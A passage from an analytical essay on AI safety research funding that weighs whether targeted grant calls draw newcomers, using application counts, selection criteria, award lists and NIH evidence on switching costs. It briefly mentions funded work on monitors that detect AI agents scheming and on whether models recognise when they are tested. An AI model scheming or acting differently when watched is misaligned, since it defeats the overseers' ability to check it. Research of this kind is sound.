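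But staff limits can't be the whole explanation, because finding a founder takes far more staff time per dollar than assessing an application. A foundation that only wanted to save time would have kept the call and done less headhunting. Coefficient Giving evidently thought its staff's time was better spent looking for the right person than reading proposals. Favaloro had also been surprised by how few excellent, ready-to-fund projects the team found when it looked for ones it was missing, which suggests a shortage of good projects as well as of people to assess them.

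Other funders have continued to issue calls. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, which Hazell helped to draft, offered about $10 million in autumn 2026 for work on how countries such as Canada, Japan and the UK could make AI development safer. The foundation asked for a first application that would take less than an hour and expected most grants to be between $100,000 and $2 million. Because other funders still use calls, one funder's change of strategy is weak evidence that calls in general have failed to recruit anyone.

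### Where the two views part

Supporters and sceptics disagree on four points, and it is possible to agree with the supporters on some and the sceptics on others.

1. Who applies. Supporters think a call written in the language of other disciplines will draw many people from them. Sceptics expect most serious applications to come from people who were already following AI safety.
2. Who is chosen. Even if outsiders apply in large numbers, grantmakers may reject nearly all of them, because their proposals are weaker or because they take longer to check.
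3. Whether money changes what people study. Supporters expect some researchers to stay with safety after a first grant. Sceptics think the cost of leaving a subject is high enough that many will go back to it when the money runs out.
4. Whether the work itself is new. A winner from another field may have planned the same project before the call and described it in the funder's terms. An insider may equally use a grant to start something that nobody had planned.

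## What funders have published about who applies

Several funders have announced how many applications they received, and one also gave the number of institutions and countries represented. None of those announcements includes a breakdown by discipline or by earlier work on safety. The disagreement over who applies should still be the easiest of the four to settle, because every funder knows who applied to its calls.

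### The Alignment Project's 800 applications

The AI Security Institute has published the most detailed figures. The first round of the Alignment Project drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The call probably reached beyond the established safety community, since 466 institutions are unlikely to all have a safety group. Many applicants presumably worked somewhere without one.

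Some institutions may have sent many more applications than the average. The AI Security Institute set no limit on the number of applications from one host organisation, as long as the projects were distinct. If 20 universities had sent ten each, they would account for about a quarter of the total, and the other 446 institutions would have sent about 1.3 each. The published totals fit both this pattern and a much more even spread.

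A bigger problem is that an institution can be new to safety funding when the researcher is not. The Institute would have announced the same figures whether the applicant from each of the 466 institutions was a computer scientist who had spent years trying to make image classifiers more reliable or an economist who had never read a paper on alignment. Companies and nonprofits could apply too, so a safety nonprofit with five staff counts as much as a university with thousands.

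The 800 figure counts applications, not people. There could be fewer than 800 lead applicants, since one researcher could lead several applications. If applications also named collaborators, the total number of people involved could be larger, perhaps by a lot. The Institute doesn't specify whether the 466 institutions include those of collaborators.

The Institute wrote that the "scale and breadth of applications" made it optimistic about the field. Its staff read every application, so they may well have seen a wide range of disciplines. But it named fields, such as economics and cognitive science, only for the projects it funded.

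### Smaller calls

The AI Security Institute's first grant scheme, the Systemic Safety Grants, paid for research on protecting infrastructure and society from AI failures. According to the Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*, the scheme received over 300 applications from universities, businesses and nonprofits in the UK and abroad.

The two schemes' terms differed too much to conclude from their application numbers that alignment is more than twice as popular as systemic safety. The earlier scheme, for systemic safety, offered at most £200,000 per project, while the Alignment Project offered up to £1 million and sometimes more. AI Security Institute's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* encouraged UK researchers at all career stages to apply, whereas the Alignment Project was advertised as a global fund. The schemes also had different rules on multiple bids. AI Safety Institute's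 *Systemic Safety Grants*, a government notice published under the Institute's former name, allowed applicants only one bid as the lead organisation. That can't have meant one bid per university, since Oxford and Edinburgh each won more than one grant, but it probably discouraged some duplicates.

A call's subject also affects how many newcomers it attracts. The systemic scheme covered risks in healthcare, law, transport and the workplace, where many of the relevant experts had never had a reason to call their work AI safety. The scheme could therefore have attracted a high share of newcomers without persuading anyone to change subject.

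The AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund opened in March 2025. Three months later, the Institute's *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund* reported over a hundred applications from the UK and around the world. This was an interim total. The announcement also invited people to apply or re-apply, so any later total could count some applicants twice.

Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* gives a similar number for a fund backed by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors. The fund chose its second group of grantees from "over 100 competitive proposals". These responded to several requests for proposals, on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents and synthetic content, so each topic may have drawn only a few dozen. "Competitive" may describe every proposal received or only those that passed an initial screening.

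In 2026, the manager of a much smaller fund wrote a more revealing account of its first round. The fund supports research on corrigibility, roughly an AI system's disposition to let people correct it, and had between $50,000 and $150,000 to give away. It received just over 100 applications by email, with a median request of $25,000. The requests totalled more than $2.4 million, at least 16 times what the fund could spend. According to an AI model's guesses, 43 per cent of applicants were in North America, 14 per cent in Europe and 8 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa.

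On a first reading, the manager judged about three quarters of the applications unpromising. The manager thought most applicants clearly didn't understand corrigibility, which suggests that many were new to it. But the manager sets a high standard and admits to not fully understanding corrigibility either. Many applicants wanted to test whether current models behave corrigibly. Almost nobody proposed philosophical work or a mathematical definition, so few philosophers or mathematicians probably applied, although some could have proposed experiments instead.

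This is one person's judgement of a small pool, and the manager didn't count newcomers. But it gives a better idea of the applicants than the large funders' totals do, because it describes what they proposed and how good the proposals were.

### Calls without a published total

The most surprising gap is that Coefficient Giving's page on its 2025 technical call doesn't give the number of applications, even though the foundation ran the call partly to measure demand for funding. The foundation could also report the number in each of its 21 research areas, which would show whether researchers wanted to work on the topics it liked best.

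OpenAI told applicants for its Superalignment Fast Grants that it expected "a lot of applications", but its pages inviting applications contain no results. A count of applicants with no alignment experience would be especially useful because the programme didn't require such experience.

Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) announced 27 projects but did not give the number of proposals. The foundation has since run its 2026 call on trustworthy AI and is a partner in the joint call on multi-agent safety. The joint call closed to applications on 9 August 2026, according to Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*. The pages for these two calls have no applicant figures because they were written to invite applications.

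The Cooperative AI Foundation didn't say how many proposals its 2024 grant programme received, but its *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025* reports that a large majority were out of scope and many of the others didn't match its priorities. The foundation funded three projects and spent less than half its budget, even though it had so many proposals that it brought in contractors to help review them.

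A call can evidently attract plenty of applicants and still leave a funder without enough projects to fund. The foundation mostly blamed its own description of the scope, which it had made as inclusive as it could. The off-topic proposals could have come from outsiders who misunderstood the subject or from AI researchers who already had a project and hoped it would fit. Several people whose rejected proposals had promising elements never sent a new version, despite encouragement and feedback. Perhaps they weren't very interested in the subject, or revising was too much work for an uncertain grant.

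For 2025, the foundation replaced the programme's broad scope with a list of research areas, which made it a targeted call. Its records therefore allow a rare comparison of applicants before and after the change. If the share of out-of-scope proposals fell while newcomers kept applying, the list probably helped outsiders find a suitable problem. If newcomers disappeared along with the out-of-scope proposals, the list mainly kept them away. The foundation also introduced short pre-proposals and a track for early-career researchers, which would make the list's effect harder to isolate, but the comparison would still be better evidence than a total from a single year.

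The Cooperative AI Foundation received 150 applications for 16 doctoral fellowships in 2024, according to *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*. That suggests healthy interest among students, but fellowships support a person's training, so this figure can't substitute for the missing number of research proposals.

In the table, "not given" means that the funder's announcements about the call contain no figure. The funder may have released one elsewhere.

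| Call | Funder | Applications | Institutions and countries | Disciplines | Earlier safety work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment Project, first round | AI Security Institute | Over 800 | 466 institutions, 42 countries | Not given | Not given |
| Systemic Safety Grants | AI Security Institute | Over 300 | UK and abroad; numbers not given | Not given | Not given |
| Challenge Fund | AI Security Institute | Over 100 in three months | UK and abroad; numbers not given | Not given | Not given |
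| AI Safety Fund, second group | Frontier Model Forum | Over 100 | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Corrigibility research, first round | Small private fund | Just over 100 | Estimated shares by region only | Not given | Not given |
| 2024 grant programme | Cooperative AI Foundation | Not given; most out of scope | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| AI Safety Science, first projects | Schmidt Sciences | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
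| 2025 technical call | Coefficient Giving | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Superalignment Fast Grants | OpenAI | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |

### Why a large total can mislead

The number of applications depends heavily on how much work it takes to apply. In 2025, Coefficient Giving urged people to "have a low bar" for sending its 300-word form, and OpenAI had earlier advised applicants to keep the main form short. Because of such invitations, the total reflects people's curiosity as much as their willingness to do the research.

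The Cooperative AI Foundation, by contrast, asked all applicants for a full proposal in 2024. If a short form takes one day and a full proposal takes ten, 100 full proposals represent more work than 800 short forms, and probably more commitment. A funder that shortens its form may see applications triple even if the number of people prepared to spend a year on safety stays the same.

Very different requests can also count equally. The 2025 technical call covered everything from credits for using AI models to money for founding a research institute. A doctoral student who wanted credits to finish an experiment and a professor planning to leave a university would each have added one to the total.

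Application totals also count some people more than once. Coefficient Giving welcomed several expressions of interest from the same person and invited some applicants to revise and resubmit. The AI Security Institute encouraged people it had turned down in its two earlier schemes to apply to the Alignment Project. The three schemes received more than 1,200 applications in total, but nobody outside the Institute can work out how many people sent them. Different funders' calls must also share some applicants, since a researcher with a finished proposal has every reason to send it to more than one.

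Double counting could make newcomers look either more or less common than they are. Established researchers hear about more calls and probably have more proposals ready. If 60 of them sent two applications each and 80 newcomers sent one each, newcomers would account for 40 per cent of the applications (80 of 200) but 57 per cent of the people (80 of 140). If newcomers instead applied repeatedly because funders kept rejecting them, double counting would overstate their share.

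AI has made the problem worse. The manager of the corrigibility fund complained that many applications were obviously written by AI, and suspected that some came from people who had just told an AI agent to get money. Many applications resembled one another, and a few were scams. It now takes almost no effort to produce 300 plausible words on any listed research area, or to adapt them for five funders. So if a call in 2026 gets twice as many applications as a similar one did in 2023, that doesn't necessarily mean twice as many researchers are interested.

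However, some AI-written applications come from people with something to offer. The manager recognised that some applicants use AI because their English is poor or because they are busy with research, and two of the suspect applications came from established academics. Excluding every application that sounds AI-written would reduce the total without giving an accurate count of serious applicants.

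The Alignment Project's figures still have some value. Speculative and duplicate entries inflate the number of applications much more easily than the number of institutions, because a second application from the same university doesn't add an institution. The 466 institutions are therefore better evidence of reach than the 800 applications, even if some of those institutions sent only speculative applications.

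### What the forms already record and what they could ask

Funders could answer part of the question from records they already have. The AI Security Institute could almost immediately publish the number of Alignment Project applications under each research priority, such as economic theory, cognitive science or interpretability. These counts would roughly indicate applicants' disciplines, though a computer scientist can also propose a project on economic theory.

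The funder could count newcomers more accurately by using the application form's links to career profiles and earlier research. If checking one applicant takes five minutes, checking 800 takes about 67 hours. A random sample of 100 would take about a day and would give the share of newcomers to within roughly 10 percentage points, enough to tell a mostly new pool from a mostly established one. The funder could have an AI model sort the applicants first, as the corrigibility fund did to estimate where its applicants lived, and check a sample by hand.

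But the form had no question about earlier safety grants or about whether the applicant had already planned the work. A few additions would fill most of the gaps:

- Which of your earlier publications, if any, do you consider AI safety research? Asking for titles lets the funder apply the same definition to everyone, which a yes-or-no answer would not.
- Which other funders have paid you to work on AI safety?
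- What field did you train in, and what field are most of your recent papers in? The two answers would separate a physicist who moved into machine learning ten years ago from one who is still publishing physics.
- Have you sent this proposal, or a similar one, to another funder? Together with a permanent researcher identifier, such as the ORCID number that the Institute already accepts, this would help funders remove duplicates.
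- Had you planned this project before you read the call, and what will you work on if we reject it?

Answers to the first four questions are fairly easy to check. The last question is the most useful for working out what a grant changes, but also the easiest to answer dishonestly. A funder could get more honest answers by keeping them from reviewers and telling applicants so, or by asking only after it has made its decisions.

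To be useful to outsiders, the published results should count each lead applicant once and report how many newcomers applied, reached the shortlist and won funding. These totals needn't identify anyone if the funder combines very small groups.

Funders should also write to rejected applicants a year later. Grantees already have to report back (the AI Security Institute, for example, requires a final report on each project), but funders normally hear nothing more from the people they reject. If most of those people had done the proposed research anyway, with other money or in their own time, that would suggest the call had attracted people already committed to the work. If most had gone back to their old subjects, the call had probably reached people whose direction a grant might have changed.

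## Who wins the grants: academics, other disciplines and repeat grantees

The AI Security Institute rejected most applicants to the Alignment Project at the first stage, based on a short form. It shortlisted 101 of more than 800 applications, or about 13 per cent. It then funded 60 of those, or 59 per cent, for an overall success rate of about 7.5 per cent.

Late donations also helped the shortlisted teams. The project had about £15 million at launch, and new partners added £12 million before the winners were announced. One of them, OpenAI, said its money did not influence selection and let the coalition fund more projects that reviewers had already vetted. The 60 awards average about £450,000, so the original £15 million would have covered about 33 awards of that size, a third of the shortlist. If reviewers had ranked newcomers just below established researchers, the extra money would have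 helped newcomers most, but the announcements don't include a ranking.

The winners come from far fewer countries than the applicants did. Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project* reports that the 60 projects are in eight countries and the applications came from 42, so at least 34 countries had applicants but no winner. Some of this could be chance, since if those 34 countries had sent two applications each, the average success rate would have given them about five awards in total. National funders may also have played a part. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation in the coalition, committed $1 million to four projects, all in Canada.

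### What the criteria reward

The AI Security Institute judged applications on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capacity. It said an application had to pass all five to succeed, so a strong idea couldn't make up for a weak team.

The innovation criterion most clearly favours newcomers. It rewarded new methods and perspectives, and the AI Security Institute encouraged work across disciplines where that would increase a project's impact. The team criterion most clearly favours experience because it includes a request for a track record. The feasibility criterion helps people who have run a funded project before and know what timetable is realistic.

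The other two criteria, relevance and actionability, probably favour insiders, though they look neutral. For relevance, applicants had to define a problem well and show that they understood it. For actionability, they had to explain how their findings would reach the people who could use them and how the work fitted the needs of industry or regulators. An economist who knows how to publish a theorem in a journal may not know which team at an AI company would want it.

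A single criterion can make a large difference when applicants must pass all of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are five criteria with independent results, and that newcomers and established researchers each have a 90 per cent chance of passing four of them. On the fifth, track record, established researchers have the same 90 per cent chance, but newcomers have only 50 per cent. About 59 per cent of established researchers would then pass all five, against 33 per cent of newcomers. If established researchers also had only a 50 per cent chance on another criterion, innovation, the two groups would pass at the same rate.

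The Institute's reviewers may have been more flexible than this. When asked which criteria mattered most at the first stage, the Institute said that it judged applications as a whole and that those most likely to succeed were relevant, feasible, useful in practice, technically sound and novel. It did not mention the team's record. That omission should encourage newcomers, although the Institute's warning to career changers is discouraging.

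Schmidt Sciences' 2026 call on trustworthy AI used a similar mix of criteria but had no separate test of originality. Schmidt Sciences asked whether a proposal engaged with the research agenda, whether the science was rigorous, and whether success would plausibly reduce the risks from advanced AI. It also considered the team's technical expertise and preferred collaborations between several lead researchers and labs. That preference favors cognitive scientists who already know someone in machine learning over those who don't.

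### How selection changes the mix

Even if most applicants are newcomers, the selection process can produce winners who are mostly established researchers. The figures in this table are invented, except for the totals, which match the Alignment Project's.

| | Applicants | Success rate | Winners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newcomers | 480 (60%) | 5% | 24 (40%) |
| Established researchers | 320 (40%) | 11.25% | 36 (60%) |
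| Total | 800 | 7.5% | 60 |

With equal success rates, newcomers would have won 36 grants instead of 24. Supporters of calls could still argue that funding 24 new people to work on safety is a lot for a small field, while sceptics could point to the 456 newcomers who got nothing.

The remedy depends on where the newcomers dropped out. If the shortlist had 41 newcomers and 60 established researchers, both groups would have done about equally well in the final round (24 of 41 and 36 of 60), and the whole gap would come from the first stage. Helping newcomers before they sent the first form might close it. If the shortlist had 61 newcomers and 40 established researchers, both groups would have passed the first stage at similar rates. In the final round, 39 per cent of newcomers would have won, even after four weeks with a sponsor, compared with 90 per cent of established researchers.

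Neither pattern would prove that reviewers were biased, since established researchers may have written better proposals. The Institute could test this by having new reviewers score a sample of old applications without names or publication lists. If established researchers' lead shrank, reputation probably explained part of it.

### Counting the winners

Four award lists are detailed enough for at least a partial count. They differ a lot in what they include, so the same rules should apply to each.

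A project counts as university-based if its first-named lead has a university post or, where the funder names no lead, if the recipient is a university. A lead counts as coming from outside computer science if both their training and their main publications are in other fields. A project counts as having earlier safety work behind it if someone named on it had already held a safety grant or written about severe risks from AI, or if the recipient works mainly on AI safety. The figures in the last column are minimums, because the lists don't describe anyone's full career.

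| Award list | Projects counted | University-based | Lead from outside computer science | Earlier safety work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment Project, February 2026 | 10 of 60 | 8 | 3, or 5 with two statisticians | At least 3 |
| Schmidt Sciences, February 2025 | 25 of 27 | 23 | 1, or 2 with a physicist who moved into technology | At least 4 |
| AI Safety Fund, second group, 2025 | 11 of 11 | 4 | No leads named | At least 2 |
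| Cooperative AI Foundation, July 2025 | 5 listed | 3 | 1, or 2 with a peace research institute | At least 1 |

The ten Alignment Project projects counted here are the ones that the Institute, the winners' institutions or CIFAR described in their announcements. They aren't a random sample, because the Institute picked three of them to show the range of the portfolio, and universities are probably better than small nonprofits at publicising their grants. The 80 per cent share of academics among these ten therefore can't be assumed to hold for all 60 winners. The Institute publishes a full list of awardees, so anyone can extend the count.

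CIFAR helped fund four of the ten. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, names Zhijing Jin and Yonatan Kahn of the University of Toronto, and Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta. Kahn is a physicist who will use simulated particle physics data to study how AI models learn. Unlike internet text, the simulations supply a known right answer. Kong and Jiang are statisticians, and whether they count as outsiders depends on how broadly computer science is defined. Jiang's project applies standard statistical tools for rare events to failures so infrequent that ordinary testing would never find them. Machine learning researchers already use a lot of statistics, but Brooks reports that they underuse these tools.

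John Duchi and Ben Van Roy of Stanford are similarly hard to classify. Duchi's post is in statistics and electrical engineering, and Van Roy's is in management science. Both have published on machine learning for years, so they are counted here as already in the field, although someone going by department names would class them as outsiders.

The other two projects aren't based at universities. One belongs to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, a German research institute that most people would call academic. The other belongs to LawZero, a nonprofit.

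Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* lists the titles of the first 27 projects but doesn't name the researchers. Granted AI, a grant-search service, reproduces an earlier version of the page that names the leads of 25. Schmidt's own pages and announcements confirm at least one lead for 23 of those, so the list looks reliable.

University professors lead almost all of the projects. The funder, Schmidt Sciences, thinks AI safety makes too little use of academics, and said at the launch that it hoped to elevate their expertise. The great majority of these professors are computer scientists. The clearest exception is Anna Leshinskaya of the University of California, Irvine, a cognitive scientist whose project is about moral decision-making. Two partners are also from outside computer science. The psychologist Thomas Costello is working on a project with FAR.AI,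 and Susu Zhang, a specialist in psychological measurement, is helping to design better tests of AI models.

Evan Miyazono is harder to classify as a newcomer or an established safety researcher. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Evan Miyazono*, he earned a doctorate in applied physics and then led research at the technology company Protocol Labs. He now works outside academia, at Atlas Computing, on a tool for writing precise specifications of what computer code should do. But he wasn't new to AI safety, because he had also directed work on the Open Agency Architecture, a proposal for building powerful AI safely.

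The count also leaves out researchers who changed fields within computer science. Sanjeev Arora of Princeton made his name in the theory of computational intractability, the study of problems that computers can't solve efficiently. He helped prove the PCP theorem, which Irving used to argue for bringing complexity theorists into alignment. But Arora had switched to the theory of machine learning many years before Schmidt Sciences funded him, so the call didn't prompt the move.

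At least four grantees, FAR.AI, Yoshua Bengio, David Krueger and Dawn Song, had done earlier safety work. Bengio, Krueger and Song had all co-authored a 2024 paper in *Science* on extreme risks from AI. The number is certainly higher under a broader definition of safety work. Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon, who sits on OpenAI's board, and Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich had both published on attacks that make AI models misbehave. Daniel Kang of the University of Illinois won money to measure how well AI agents can carry out cyberattacks, and Adams (2025), in *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI*, connects the project to Kang's existing work on cybersecurity. The list could consist mostly of veterans if research on attacks and security counts as safety work, but many of the same people could be newcomers if only work on severe risks counts.

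Only four of the Frontier Model Forum's 11 AI Safety Fund grantees are universities: Caltech, Morgan State, Illinois and Toronto. The others include companies such as Faculty AI and Nemesys Insights, and nonprofits such as SecureBio. Much of the expertise in the fund's topics, such as biosecurity and cybersecurity, is outside universities, so the low academic share reflects the topics and who could apply. It isn't evidence that reviewers disliked academics.

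The Forum doesn't name the lead researchers, so their disciplines can't be counted. Caltech's project, on using AI to detect biological threats, could easily have a biologist in charge. Two grantees, Apollo Research and FAR.AI, are established safety organisations. SecureBio is harder to classify because it works on biological risks in general, including those from AI.

The **Cooperative AI Foundation**'s list, last updated on 22 July 2025, describes five grants, and the foundation had made four more that it hadn't yet described. Three of the five went to researchers at New York University, Harvard and Uppsala. The other two went to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and to Mia Taylor at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a nonprofit that has long studied how advanced AI could lead to conflict.

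The Uppsala grant shows that labels like "early-career" and "outsider" can mislead. It was the first from the foundation's track for early-career researchers, and it went to Sophia Hatz, an associate professor of peace and conflict research. Hatz comes from outside computer science, but she already led a working group on international AI governance. She will measure AI systems' capacity for coercion, which a conflict researcher may well understand better than most computer scientists.

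### Economists, physicists and safety specialists

Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are the winners who best fit the supporters' case. They specialise in mechanism design (choosing rules that lead self-interested people to a good outcome) and information design (choosing who learns what). With colleagues, they plan to model how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time, and to study what happens when designers can choose what the system remembers. A developer can delete a fact from an AI system's memory, but people can't reliably forget one on request, so some incentives that wouldn't work on people could work on AI systems.

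The Institute's announcement doesn't mention any earlier safety work by either economist, and they are very probably newcomers. They are also two of the best-known economic theorists in the world, so reviewers would easily have seen that they could do the work. Their success is therefore weak evidence of the chances of an unknown economist with an equally good idea.

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are a mixed case, because they are physicists who already worked on machine learning. Their project concerns optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. Current optimisers can produce strong models, but researchers can't easily predict which of many possible solutions a run will reach. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca had developed an optimiser whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. The team will test it at a larger scale and try to steer training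 away from simpler, misaligned solutions.

Silverstein therefore had a method ready to apply before the grant. She may still be new to safety, since better optimisers are useful for training any model.

LawZero was a newcomer only in the sense that it was a young organisation when it won its grant. Its founder, Bengio, is among the most prominent people in AI safety. The grant supports what LawZero calls Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. One part records where information on the web came from and how far to trust it, so that the model can separate fact from opinion. Another pairs a component that proposes hypotheses with one that checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.

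Bengio is also one of the Alignment Project's expert advisers, along with Kolter and Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research. The advisers guide the project's direction and research focus, and public descriptions of their role don't include scoring applications. The Institute said it would take conflicts of interest into account during the reviews. There is no sign that Bengio influenced the award. But he founded LawZero and helped guide the programme that then funded it, which sceptics will see as an example of how small the field is.

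Apollo Research is the clearest example of a specialist. It was already known for testing whether AI models scheme, which means pursuing their own goals while hiding this from people. The AI Safety Fund paid it to build monitors that look for scheming in what an AI agent writes and does, without access to the model's internal workings. A funder that wants a result soon should expect to fund a specialist, since few other groups could have started at once. The grant may have produced a good deal of extra research, but the only newcomers it could have brought in were any staff Apollo hired.

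### Repeat grantees and renewals

A renewal, such as Coefficient Giving's 2026 grant to Epoch AI, continues support for the same work and usually means that the project went well. A new grant to someone the funder already knows pays for different work, and may be made because the funder trusts them or can check them quickly.

The named winners include both newcomers and researchers already in the field. Bengio's earlier grant from Schmidt Sciences was for a guardrail described as a step towards a "Cautious Scientist AI". The Alignment Project's award to LawZero supports Scientist AI, so it looks like a continuation of that work under different funders, which a funder checking only its own records would miss.

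Jin had also won a Schmidt grant, with Mrinmaya Sachan of ETH Zurich, to use interpretability to check whether a model had already seen the questions in a test. Her Alignment Project grant is on a different subject, game-theoretic guarantees about groups of AI agents. Jonas Geiping's Schmidt grant, with Matthias Hein, was about how safely agents behave over long periods. He then won an Alignment Project grant with Sahar Abdelnabi and Maksym Andriushchenko to study whether models can tell when someone is testing them, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026). That grant supports five full-time researchers for two years, and some of them could be newcomers even though Geiping isn't.

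At least three of the ten Alignment Project teams therefore had a member, or in LawZero's case a founder, who had already received a safety grant. One of these three teams' Alignment Project grants looks like a continuation of the earlier work, and the other two are for new subjects.

A funder can also know someone well without having funded their safety research. Jin, Kong and Jiang all held AI chairs from CIFAR before it helped fund their alignment projects. Schmidt Sciences' *Awardees* lists Ganguli as a winner in its Polymaths programme, which supports scientists across many fields. Such people have an advantage over strangers, but these earlier awards don't make them repeat safety grantees.

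The largest public records belong to Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In 2025, Coefficient Giving listed more than 200 AI grants, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund made 89 grants worth about $35 million, most of them for reducing risks from AI. These totals don't show how many recipients had received a grant before. Calculating a repeat rate requires matching the names against earlier years, which can go wrong in several ways.

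The most obvious way to mistake a repeat grantee for a newcomer is to compare only two successive years. Epoch AI and Redwood Research, for example, both have multi-year grants. Unless they get another grant in the meantime, both will be missing from the 2027 list, and Epoch AI could look new to the funder if it returns in 2029. The comparison has to go back at least as many years as the longest grant lasts.

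Matching universities by name causes the opposite error, because it can make a newcomer look like a repeat grantee. The University of Toronto hosts one of the AI Safety Fund's grantees, one of the leads on Schmidt's first list, and two Alignment Project winners, so it would count as a repeat grantee several times over. But Kahn, the physicist, has no earlier safety grant on any of these lists and simply works at the same university as Jin. University grants therefore have to be matched by researcher.

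Even a correct repeat-grantee rate would mean different things for the two funders. Coefficient Giving finds most of its grants through its own research, so a high rate there would be weak evidence about its calls. The Survival and Flourishing Fund takes applications in rounds. These aren't targeted calls, but they make its record the better test of whether open competition favours people the funder already knows. Its record would still need sorting by hand, because many of its grantees are organisations that need money every year. A high rate could mean that the fund is sustaining good organisations or that it rarely funds new ones.

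Schmidt Sciences' awardees provide limited evidence on whether a second call reaches new people. When it announced its first 27 projects, it planned more calls to bring in new awardees. It has since funded a second group, on the safety of models that reason at length before answering. Its awardee directory now lists at least 29 people in the programme who aren't among the known leads of the first group. A few may belong to the two early projects whose leads Granted AI doesn't name, but most must have joined later.

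A repeat rate can't be calculated from the directory, because it normally lists each person once, however many grants they have. It is also incomplete, omitting Arora and Kolter. Even so, Schmidt Sciences clearly didn't just fund the same people again, though many of the 29 could still be veterans of the field. One of them, Owain Evans, had worked on alignment for about a decade.

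## Whether grant money makes scientists change subject, and whether they stay

Winning a safety grant doesn't commit a researcher to staying in AI safety. Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris could finish their project on what AI systems remember and return to ordinary economic theory. Whether people like them stay depends partly on switching costs, which are the time, skill and reputation a researcher gives up by moving to a new subject. An economist has measured these costs for American medical research.

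### The price of a small move

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main public funder of medical research, awards some grants through open competitions, in which scientists can propose almost anything. It awards others through targeted calls, known as requests for applications, which have their own budgets and specify the research topic. One was for new technologies to study the human microbiome, the microbes that live in and on the body.

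In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers of Harvard used these calls to estimate how much money it takes to change what scientists work on. Myers concluded that it takes a substantial amount to get someone to work on "marginally different topics."

To measure how far a call was from a scientist's past work, Myers compared the call's objectives with the scientist's earlier publications. The online appendix to Myers's *The Elasticity of Science* gives the formula, which comes from an existing method for finding related biomedical papers. In simplified form:

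similarity of A and B = the sum, over all topics, of (weight of the topic in A × weight of the topic in B ÷ how common the topic is)

The weight depends on how often a document mentions the topic. A shared topic that is a hundred times rarer also counts a hundred times as much, so two documents about the same monkey virus get a much higher similarity score than two that both mention cells.

Myers then looked at who applied. Among roughly 140,000 potential applicants, the average chance of applying to a given call was about 1 in 1,800. Both money and similarity raised that chance, but the effect of money was harder to measure because a large budget also attracts more rivals, which deters some scientists. Simple application figures therefore understate how much scientists respond to money.

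Myers corrected for this by first predicting each scientist's chance of applying from the call's budget and its similarity to their work. Myers then added up everyone else's predicted chances to get the number of rivals a scientist would expect, and estimated the effects again with that number included. In one version, the correction raised the estimated effect of a bigger budget by more than 70 per cent. Similarity still mattered about four times as much as budget. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how much values typically vary) in similarity raised the chance of applying by 17.5 in 10,000, against about 4 in 10,000 for the same increase in budget.

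The effect was also concentrated among the scientists closest to each call. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1 per cent for similarity to a call had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

An earlier version of the paper reported that a one-standard-deviation change of subject requires four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year, according to the abstract reproduced in *The elasticity of science* (2018) on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. These figures imply starting funds of about $333,000 a year, since quadrupling that adds about $1 million.

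One of Myers's examples shows how small such a move is. Suppose a virologist has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in rhesus monkeys would be an easy next project. Testing a vaccine against simian immunodeficiency virus (SIV) in the same species is one standard deviation further away. Myers estimates that the virologist would find the SIV project at $1.33 million a year only as attractive as the dengue project at $333,000 a year.

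These are expected sums, so they depend on the chance of winning as well as the size of the grant. A funder could therefore make a call four times as valuable to applicants by raising the success rate from 7.5 to 30 per cent, without making any grant larger.

The size of the awards is further evidence that changing subject is hard. If scientists could do it easily, they would crowd into any call that paid better than the open competitions until it was no longer worth the extra effort. But Myers found that a gap remained. Among awards to the same scientist, the first year of a targeted grant was worth about 22 per cent more than the first year of an open grant.

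However, part of this price may not reflect distance. NIH staff told Myers that they used calls to fill gaps in their portfolio. A gap may exist because scientists think the area is unpromising, and they would then want extra money to work on it even if they already had the skills.

### Who answered the NIH's calls

The appendix also compares 4,949 applications to targeted calls with 29,488 open applications, mostly from the early 2000s.

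| | Open applications | Targeted calls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From a "new investigator" | 25.9% | 19.5% |
| From someone with a medical degree | 30.0% | 37.8% |
| For a study involving humans | 38.4% | 60.2% |
| Applicant's earlier papers as first or last author (average) | 17.5 | 17.3 |

New investigators are roughly people who haven't yet won a major NIH research grant, so they are new to the funder. Their share was about a quarter smaller in the targeted calls than in the open competitions. That supports the sceptics, since one might expect a call that lists its topics to attract people the funder doesn't know. The table covers only the applications Myers used to study what grants produce, about half of which were funded, so the full pools may have looked different.

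But experienced applicants can change direction. Myers (2023) reports in a set of lecture slides, *The Economics of Science*, that applications to targeted calls were less similar to the applicants' past work than open applications were. The NIH's calls therefore seem to have done more to shift established scientists' research slightly than to bring in new scientists. An AI safety funder could be quite happy with the same result, but it shouldn't describe it as recruiting newcomers.

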